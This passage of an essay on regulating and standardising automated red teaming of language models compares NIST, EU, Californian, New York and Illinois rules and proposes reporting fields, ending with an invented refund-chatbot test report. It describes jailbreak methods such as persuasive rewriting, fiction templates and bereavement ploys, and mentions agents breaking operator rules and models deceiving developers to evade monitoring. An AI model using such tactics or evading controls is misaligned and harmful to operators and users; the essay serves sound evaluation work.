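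NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents:

| Stage | Practices |
| --- | --- |
| Prepare | Put technical controls in place; prepare staff to respond |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Keep and analyse evidence; shut down the unwanted activity |
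| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; share information publicly |

These practices cover much of what went wrong at OpenAI, where staff let a suspicious run continue and agents set up a new message board soon after the tests resumed. Their definition of a "control incident" includes only significant actions that break the operator's rules or security measures and that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take.

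If an AI attacker tricks the shop's refund agent into paying a false claim, that isn't a control incident, even if it exposes a serious weakness, because an adversarial source directed the payment. If the attacker broke into the shop's payroll system on its own initiative, that would probably be one. The advice to notify the government and the public therefore applies to attackers that exceed their instructions, not to jailbreaks found by attackers that follow them.

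The agencies mainly had in mind agents that work on long tasks with little supervision. An attacker that probes a company's systems for weeks fits that description, but one that exchanges ten messages with a chatbot hardly does.

### Standards from ISO and OWASP

The international bodies ISO and IEC are jointly writing a technical specification on red teaming AI, numbered 42119-7. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists its planned contents, which include definitions, ways to identify risks, methods for planning and running a test, and procedures for documenting and reporting the findings. The specification should apply to all types of AI system, and its published scope does not distinguish between human and automated attackers.

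The specification is still at an early stage. ISO/IEC registered the project in April 2025, and the German standards body DIN still listed it as an approved work item on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, in late August 2026. Companies can't yet claim to comply with it, and ISO/IEC could still add rules for AI attackers.

The second part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), is already available and applies general software-testing standards to AI. Testers who follow it are expected to choose their methods according to the risks. The eighth part, also titled *Artificial intelligence*, will cover the quality and safety of systems that answer written prompts. It lists red teaming as one of its methods and is meant to build on the unfinished seventh part, so a delay to the seventh may affect the eighth.

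OWASP's red-teaming manual is already available, but it is also voluntary. A client could make the manual or the Japanese guide binding by requiring it in a contract.

### The European Union's duty to test

The EU's AI Act imposes the clearest legal duty to attack a model. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the EU market, to evaluate those models, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The article doesn't specify whether people or programs should carry out the attacks, so a provider could use either or both.

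The same article requires standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, but ISO/IEC hasn't finished its red-teaming specification. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that fills part of the gap. Signing is voluntary, but following the code helps a company show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show this another way.

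The code lists red teaming among the methods a developer may use to evaluate a model. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code's third appendix requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result reflects the model's behaviour and not a flaw in the method, such as a judge that mistakes refusals for successes. External validity means that the result holds under real conditions, and reproducibility means that somebody else can repeat the evaluation.

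Tests are harder to reproduce with an AI attacker than with a fixed list of prompts. The attacker may write different messages on each run, and the company that hosts the attacking model may withdraw it. A second team following the same procedure with the same budget wouldn't get the same conversations.

Another part of the appendix comes close to requiring automated attacks, though it doesn't mention them. Where misuse is part of the risk, developers must try as hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities as realistic misusers would. If those misusers can run an automated search for a few hundred dollars, a test that uses only human attackers may not meet this requirement. The code also requires developers to assess how easily someone could get around their safeguards.

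#### What developers report to the Commission

Companies that sign the code send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, with their evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can help a reader understand a test of a few hundred questions, but they show very little about an automated attack with hundreds of thousands of attempts, in which successes may be rare and the judge may have mislabelled many of them.

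The public sees less than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of the report only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards. Withholding the text of a working jailbreak is reasonable, but a company could disclose the attack budget and the judge without helping attackers.

The Act also requires reports of serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure. The code sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. A jailbreak that testers find and fix before anyone misuses it wouldn't normally count as a serious incident.

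Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model's access to the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could in principle have its experts run their own automated attack, and it would learn much more from that than from five samples.

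### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must also cover how they use outside parties to assess those risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

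The law doesn't prescribe a method of red teaming. A company has to carry out the testing it promises in its framework, such as automated attacks before each release, but if it promises only human testing, the law doesn't require more. Two companies could comply while publishing attack success rates that mean different things, or no rates at all.

California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to bring out this behaviour does not count.

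The exception protects honest testing because a developer doesn't have to report each time its model deceives it in a test designed to elicit deception. It might not cover an AI attacker that deceives its operator while testing another model, since the operator designed that test to find weaknesses in the target. It would still be debatable whether the attacker's behaviour showed a materially higher risk.

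New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

The version of this law that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further, requiring developers to keep enough detail about their tests for a third party to repeat them. For automated attacks, this rule would probably have required developers to record the attacking model's version, instructions and budget. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

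Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit differs from a red-team test because auditors can check whether a company followed its own plan without prompting the model. They could still improve automated testing by comparing a sample of the test logs with the published results.

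### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A signatory could meet the testing promise with a human or automated red team, or skip testing if it judged it inappropriate.

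### Duties compared

| Instrument | Force | Is automated testing named? | What must be reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan's red-teaming guide, version 1.10 | Voluntary | Yes, with separate entries for automated tools and AI agents | Recommended: scenarios, successful attacks, reasons for counting them, and repairs |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Automated benchmarks only | Nothing compulsory; one part covers good reporting |
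| International network's guide | Voluntary | Yes, but it excludes red teaming | Recommended: the purpose of the evaluation |
| US practices of October 2026 | Voluntary | Covers evaluations of agents, not automated attacks on guardrails | Recommended: control incidents, to those affected, the government and the public |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Unfinished in August 2026 | Not in its published scope | Reporting procedures planned |
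| EU AI Act | Binding | No, but it requires adversarial testing | Documentation of tests, on request; serious incidents |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary route to compliance with the Act | Names red teaming without separate rules for AI attackers | Evaluation results and samples, to the AI Office; a public summary where necessary |
| California SB 53 | Binding | No | Safety framework and risk summaries, to the public; critical incidents, to the state |
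| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | No separate rules for AI attackers | Safety framework, to the public; critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from January 2027 | Its main addition is independent audits | Annual audits from 2028 |
| Paris Call | Political promise | No; outside testing "where appropriate" | Shared warnings about serious incidents |

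## Whether automated testing needs its own protocol

European and American laws mostly let developers choose whether people or software attack their models in testing. Whether automated testing needs separate rules depends on how much changes when software replaces human testers. Experiments and incidents so far suggest that the change is smaller than one might expect.

### What changes when software attacks

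Human and automated results share several weaknesses. Both look stronger when testers pool their attackers. Hagendorff and colleagues' 97.14% combined results from four AI attackers and nine targets, and the people in Nasr and colleagues' contest beat all 29 shared scenarios only when their results were combined. Both kinds of attacker also repeat themselves. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning tends to reuse the first trick that works, and one person in Gray Swan's contest submitted 63 nearly identical attacks. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six early exercises and found that some testers with little time kept probing the same risk because it was an easy way to get harmful answers.

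Numbers from human tests can also depend on rules that a reader wouldn't guess. In the bounty programmes for Constitutional Classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from participants whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, since the others might have been using their access for something else. A different cutoff would have changed the number of attempts counted. Participants also reported their own hours, so memory errors could have changed the recorded time to find a jailbreak.

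Some differences remain:

| | When people attack | When software attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effort | Hours and pay | Calls to each model, computing cost and development time |
| Hidden reasons for a failed attack | The tester lacked skill, time or interest | The attacking model refused, or its harness cut the conversation short |
| Repeating the test | The testers may have left, or learned from the first round | A copy can start again at once, unless its model has been withdrawn |
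| After the developer blocks a jailbreak | Someone has to think of another | The program can search for another |
| Keeping the attacker within scope | Contracts and the law give testers reasons to stop | The tester has to contain the attacker and control who has copies |

The differences in effort, failure and repetition require different entries in a test report. Safe handling, which includes containing an attacker and controlling its copies, would need rules even if nobody published attack success rates.

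### The case for separate rules

Few people have explicitly argued for a complete, separate set of rules for automated testing. The Technology Coalition comes close when it says that manual and automated tests are used to answer different questions, but it asks only that readers know which kind they are looking at. The Japan AI Safety Institute treats testing with AI agents as a separate method. MLCommons has gone further in practice, with a benchmark made entirely of scripted attacks.

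The main argument for a separate protocol is that an automated result means little without details of the attacker and its budget. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models. Against Vicuna-7B, a method that keeps rewriting the request succeeded on 64% of 50 requests, and a science-fiction template succeeded on 32%. They then cut the rewriting method from five searches to one and gave the template five tries instead of one. The rewriting method's rate fell to 16% and the template's rose to 66%, which reversed the ranking. They ran each version only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the two methods shifted by 82 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

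Common benchmarks don't remove this problem. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that testers can share a set of requests and a judge while each attack keeps its own search settings, and proposes giving every attack the same number of calls to the target. That rule would be useful for automated attacks but odd for people, who may think for an hour between messages. Human results also depend on budget, so a report on either kind of test needs to state the budget, in units that suit the attacker.

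A second argument is that AI judges may share the attacker's blind spots. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the model Qwen3-30B reworded requests persuasively for one of the attacks and then graded the answers. It counted 79 of 150 cases as successes, while a separately trained classifier counted 10. A bias toward its own style of persuasion could explain the gap. But when Qwen3-30B guided another attack, PAIR, it counted 31 successes and the classifier counted 69. The experiment therefore gives a reason to use different models as attacker and judge, but it doesn't show which way using the same model biases the result. Human contests also use AI judges, so a rule requiring an independent final judge should cover both human and automated testing.

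Another argument for separate rules is that automated testing can produce more findings than people can sort, but human testers can do this too. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed an organiser of jailbreaking competitions who had received more than two million chats in one of them, far more than he could pay anyone to read.

The strongest argument for a separate protocol is that an automated attacker can be dangerous to release. Microsoft's testers acknowledge in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that PyRIT, their toolkit, can jailbreak a target automatically using uncensored versions of powerful models. Microsoft published PyRIT anyway so that other organisations could test their own systems, whereas OpenAI kept GPT-Red private. Both decisions are defensible, since PyRIT mostly packages known methods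 and OpenAI trained GPT-Red to find new ones. Human testers don't pose the same risk, because nobody can copy a human expert onto a thousand computers. The argument supports a rule about who may hold a copy of the attacker, but it gives no reason to calculate or report success rates differently.

### The case against separate rules

Chouldechova and colleagues' requirements for a sound comparison apply to any attacker, and Feffer and colleagues proposed one bank of questions for all red teaming. Both approaches rely on the assumption that the same basic questions suit every test, although neither group was addressing whether automated testing needs separate rules.

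Separate rules would also be hard to apply to attacks that combine human and automated work, as some attacks on Constitutional Classifiers did. Testers would have to decide which set applied, and might choose the easier one. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers by approach, and the largest group, with 42 papers, already used mixed methods, in which AI models helped with work that people had been doing by hand.

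The counterargument is that general rules can be too vague to help. Feffer and colleagues want every report to cover at least the resources used, whether the exercise met its stated goals, what the developer did about the findings, and any other evaluations of the system. A company could meet all four requirements without naming the model that wrote the attacks.

#### Tests that go out of date

A detailed protocol can become obsolete, or developers can train their models to pass it. The recent history of MLCommons' benchmark illustrates both risks. MLCommons did not publish scores again until October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that known jailbreak techniques raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% across eight open-weight models. The benchmark still covers only single messages, although multi-turn attacks and prompt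 injection are now central concerns.

Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. They may have learned to refuse any prompt that looks like a jailbreak, whatever its content. Maple and colleagues list other possible explanations, including judge errors and models failing to understand the disguised requests. If the first explanation is right, the benchmark partly measures whether a model recognises familiar attacks, and a new style of attack could produce very different results.

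MLCommons keeps its exact attacks secret to make training against them harder. This only slows such training, because the general techniques are public. A protocol would stay useful longer if it specified what testers must record and let them choose the attacks. Microsoft's testers similarly warn that individual frameworks are often too restrictive, and offer their own as a set of parts that other teams can adapt.

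#### Who gets left out

The most far-reaching objection is that an automated track could crowd out experts and the people a system might harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse datasets for red teaming. Twenty described the work as a search for prompts that succeed, and 19 studied only single messages. None had worked with experts outside computer science on red teaming, though one said that judging instructions for making poison gas requires a professional.

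Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that this approach overlooks the setting, the kind of interaction and who is at risk. One interviewee couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the one where he worked. Another had asked a model whether prolonged phone use would affect his eyesight. In English it replied sarcastically that going blind now would spare him trouble later, and in Chinese it told him to stop worrying and use the phone freely. Neither answer required a jailbreak, so a test that counts successful jailbreaks would miss both.

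Microsoft's testers say that harmful content is probably worse when a chatbot produces it for an ordinary user who stumbled on it than when it produces the same content for an attacker. They have tested chatbots with conversations in which the user is grieving or talks about self-harm, and are writing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. An AI attacker could play a grieving customer, but someone still has to judge whether a reply would comfort or hurt a real customer who is grieving.

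These interviews are good evidence that much academic red teaming is narrow. They are weaker evidence about companies, since 15 of the interviewees were doctoral students and only three of the people who accepted came from industry. They also don't show that automation caused the narrowness. Microsoft relies heavily on PyRIT but also consults outside experts. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* suggests that structured tools could take over a large share of current testing, freeing people to question how a system is designed and whether it should exist.

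*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes two public exercises with wider participation: a pilot for NIST that any adult living in the United States could enter, and a challenge in Singapore that looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. If a regulator accepted an automated score as sufficient, companies would have less reason to pay for such exercises.

#### Testing for show

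Feffer and colleagues warned in 2024 that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. All six exercises they reviewed found problems, but none led the developer to hold back the model. Automation could make security theater easier, because a company could run a weak attacker a million times, report a tiny attack success rate and receive credit for the scale of its testing.

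The Technology Coalition, whose members are technology companies working against online child abuse, warns against rewarding whoever reports the fewest failures. A rising count may mean a company has become better at finding problems. A public ranking of companies by automated score would encourage them to use the weakest attacker the rules allow. Readers can spot a weak attacker only if the report describes it and shows what it achieved elsewhere. The risk of weak attackers is therefore a reason both to avoid a separate score and to require extra information about automated attackers.

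### One protocol with extra fields

A shared protocol, with some fields that apply only to automated attackers, would meet most of the objections from both sides. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting how a model performs on chemical and biological benchmarks, already works in a similar way. It sets out 28 criteria, some of which apply only "when applicable". Its first version leaves out red teaming, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), so a shared protocol could borrow its structure but would need different criteria.

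Feffer and colleagues' question bank supplies some of the content. It already asks whether automated tools, including AI, support the exercise, which tools they are and why the team chose them. Nguyen and colleagues list far more detailed records that would let another researcher repeat a test. Combined with the lessons from earlier experiments, their lists suggest these extra fields for an automated attacker:

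- the attacking model's version, instructions and harness, and what it knew about the target's defences
- separate counts of calls to the target, the attacking model and the judge, including failed calls and retries
- the rule for stopping, and how the program chose which answers to submit for judging
- whether the final judge also guided the attack
- how many conversations contained no real attack
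- how the same attacker did against a target with known weaknesses
- what the attacker could reach during the test, and who holds a copy of it

Human testing would have its own fields, such as the testers' expertise, languages, pay and hours, and how the team measured those hours. A team that used both human and automated testers would fill in both sets of fields.

The drawback is that the form is long. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim to have every record on their own list, and a small company would struggle to produce them all. A workable version would have a short public report and a fuller log that the company keeps for auditors. For a test of the online shop's chatbot, the public part could fit on a page.

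### How each step of testing would change

#### Scoping the test

Microsoft's testers start with a possible real-world harm and work backwards to the attacks that might cause it. This order matters more with automated attackers, because it is easy to run every attack in a toolkit and decide afterwards what the results mean. Starting with the harm can also save money, since a small model that can't read coded messages doesn't need thousands of tests that use them.

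The team should write its scoring rules before the first attack, as Oathout and colleagues advise, and the owner should state what result would delay a release. People who know the users should help choose which harms to test for. For a shop with many elderly customers, for instance, confusing advice might matter as much as forbidden refunds.

#### Choosing the attackers

One automated attacker is rarely enough, because a target may resist one method and fail against another. A sensible minimum would be two attackers that work in different ways, plus some testing by a skilled person who has seen their results and can concentrate on what they didn't try.

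The team should also send the plain requests as many times as the attacker gets to try, as Chouldechova and colleagues advise. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, a judge that looks only for refusal phrases recorded at least one success on every request. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, the figure was 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand found about 42%.

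#### Reading a sample

People should read some conversations that the judge marked as failures as well as those it marked as successes. Translating requests into less common languages seemed to be the best of Nguyen and colleagues' eight attacks when they looked for refusal phrases, with a success rate of 96.0%, but it was the worst, at 2.7%, when Qwen3-30B judged the answers. They read 50 of the answers and found that in 31 the model had merely translated the request back into English.

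Oathout and colleagues have graders score the request before they see the reply, because a harmless reply makes the request look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious. The graders also score the conversation as a whole, since three harmless-looking answers may add up to a working tool. Microsoft's testers found AI judges less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, so specialists should read the sample in those fields. This would change academic practice. Only eight of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed reported any human evaluation, and most of the 22 mentioned no particular criteria for choosing evaluators.

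#### Grouping repeats

The report should give the number of separate weaknesses and the number of successful attacks under each. Yang and colleagues' toolkit records each finding with the exact messages that established it, a severity rating and a suggested repair. This lets a reviewer check whether two findings are the same. Grouping findings always involves some judgement, so the report should also explain how the team did it.

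#### Retesting after updates

The team should test again after each important update to a model, its instructions or its tools. It should replay the old attacks, search for new ones, and check that any fixes haven't made the system refuse harmless requests. If the team has switched to a better attacker since the last test, it should also run the new attacker on the old version.

Srivastava and colleagues recommend several successive runs. Published results should list any changes in the method alongside changes in the numbers, as the Technology Coalition suggests.

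#### Letting outsiders test

Outside researchers need permission to attack a system, or they may lose their accounts. An interviewee told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that OpenAI had banned his lab's access because its red-teaming study generated harmful content. Automated attacks make such bans more likely because they involve many suspicious requests.

Developers could offer registered research accounts with a stated query limit and a contact person. They should record whether monitoring and bans applied to these accounts. Published costs would also help outsiders, such as universities and charities, tell whether they could afford a similar test. None of the six exercises in Feffer and colleagues' review came with a complete cost figure.

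#### Deciding what to withhold

Maple and colleagues offer a reasonable division between what to publish and what to withhold. MLCommons publishes its scoring rubric, the judge's error rates, and each model's overall grade. It withholds the attack prompts, the code and the judge's exact settings, and reserves the full evidence for authorised reviewers. The team treated every decision to publish as irreversible and considered the worst realistic use of each item instead of its typical use.

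MLCommons also withheld each model's results for particular kinds of harm, partly because it couldn't yet give proper margins of error. Child-safety experts had advised that such results on child sexual exploitation would be valuable to organisations that respond to it. MLCommons expects to publish the withheld results once its measurements are accurate enough, but for indiscriminate weapons it expects to only ever publish averages across all the models.

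When a company withholds details for security reasons, STREAM accepts confirmation from a third party instead. Red-teaming reports could use the same rule, with an auditor confirming that the logs support the published rate without releasing any working attacks. Access to a trained attacker model should be the most tightly controlled.

### An invented test report

The following invented report describes a test of the online shop's chatbot. Its last column shows which fields every test would need.

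| Field | Entry | Who fills it in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Refund chatbot, version 4.2, with its reply classifier on and account bans off | Every test |
| Threat model | A customer with one account who wants money that the shop's policy forbids | Every test |
| Success rule | The chatbot promises a refund or store credit that the policy forbids | Every test |
| Threshold set in advance | Delay the launch if attacks still meet more than 4 of 40 goals after repairs | Every test |
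| Attempts | 40 goals, with 25 conversations each of up to 10 messages | Every test |
| Attacker | One AI model with its refusals removed; version, instructions and harness on file; no information about the classifier | Automated tests |
| Calls and cost | 7,400 calls to the chatbot, 7,600 to the attacking model and 1,000 to the judge; $180 | Automated tests |
| Check on the attacker | Met 31 of the 40 goals on an older version with known weaknesses | Automated tests |
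| Conversations without a real attack | 120 of 1,000 | Automated tests |
| Custody of the attacker | Ran without internet access; the testing firm holds the only copy | Automated tests |
| Judge | An AI model from another company, which played no part in the attack; flagged 60 conversations | Tests with an AI judge |
| Human review | Of the 60 flagged conversations, 48 were real successes; a random 164 of the other 820 real attacks contained 2 more | Tests with an AI judge |
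| Goals met | 15 of 40 | Every test |
| Plain requests, 25 tries each | Met 5 of those 15 goals and no others | Every test that reports a rate |
| Separate weaknesses | Bereavement (39 successes), claimed manager's approval (7), confusion over purchase dates (2), store credit (2) | Every test |
| Human testers | Two people, 16 hours in all; found one further weakness, involving gifts | Human tests |
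| Retest of version 4.3 | Replayed attacks met 1 of the 15 goals; a new search with the same attacker and budget met 6 of 40 | Every test |
| Harmless requests refused | 12 of 500 before repairs and 31 of 500 after | Every test |
| Decision | Launch delayed | Every test |
| Withheld | Attack messages and the attacker's instructions; an outside auditor has both | Every test |

The judge flagged 60 of 1,000 conversations, so the shop could truthfully advertise an attack success rate of 6%. A critic could also truthfully put the rate at 37.5%, which is the share of goals the attacker met when given 25 tries at each.

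A reader can calculate a better estimate than the 6%. Excluding the 120 conversations without an attack leaves 880 attempts. The reviewers checked a fifth of the unflagged attacks and found two missed successes, which suggests about ten in all. Adding the 48 confirmed successes gives 58 in 880 attempts, or 6.6%. Because the sample was small, the number of missed successes could be from two to about 36, so the rate for this run could be between 5.7% and 9.5%.

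The two missed conversations also show a fault in the judge that more reviewers would not have found by reading only the flagged conversations. Both involved store credit, which the judge seems to have ignored, so the shop should correct the judge's instructions and have it mark all the conversations again.

The most useful entries for the shop's engineers are the weaknesses. Bereavement accounts for 39 of the 50 confirmed successes, but fixing only that would leave three weaknesses the software found and one the human testers found. Five goals needed only a plain request, so honest customers are probably already receiving promises the shop doesn't intend to keep.

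The retest results are the reason for the delay. The repairs stopped nearly all the old attacks, but a new search still met six goals, above the shop's own limit of four. The repaired chatbot also refuses 6.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.4%. The managers might decide that a few forbidden refunds would cost less than annoying so many customers, and they can use the report's figures to work that out.

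The attacker never met 25 of its goals on version 4.2, but that doesn't prove the chatbot is safe against them. Even if all 25 conversations for a goal were real and independent attacks, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 11% per conversation. The failures are still some evidence of safety, because the attacker's 31 successes on the older version show that it can find weaknesses in this kind of chatbot.

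If a rival supplier offers the shop a different chatbot and advertises an attack success rate of 2%, the shop should ask how many tries the attacker had at each goal, what the same attacker achieved on a weak system and how many harmless requests the chatbot refuses. If the supplier can't answer, the shop could run its own attacker against the rival chatbot for about $180, plus the cost of having people read the results.
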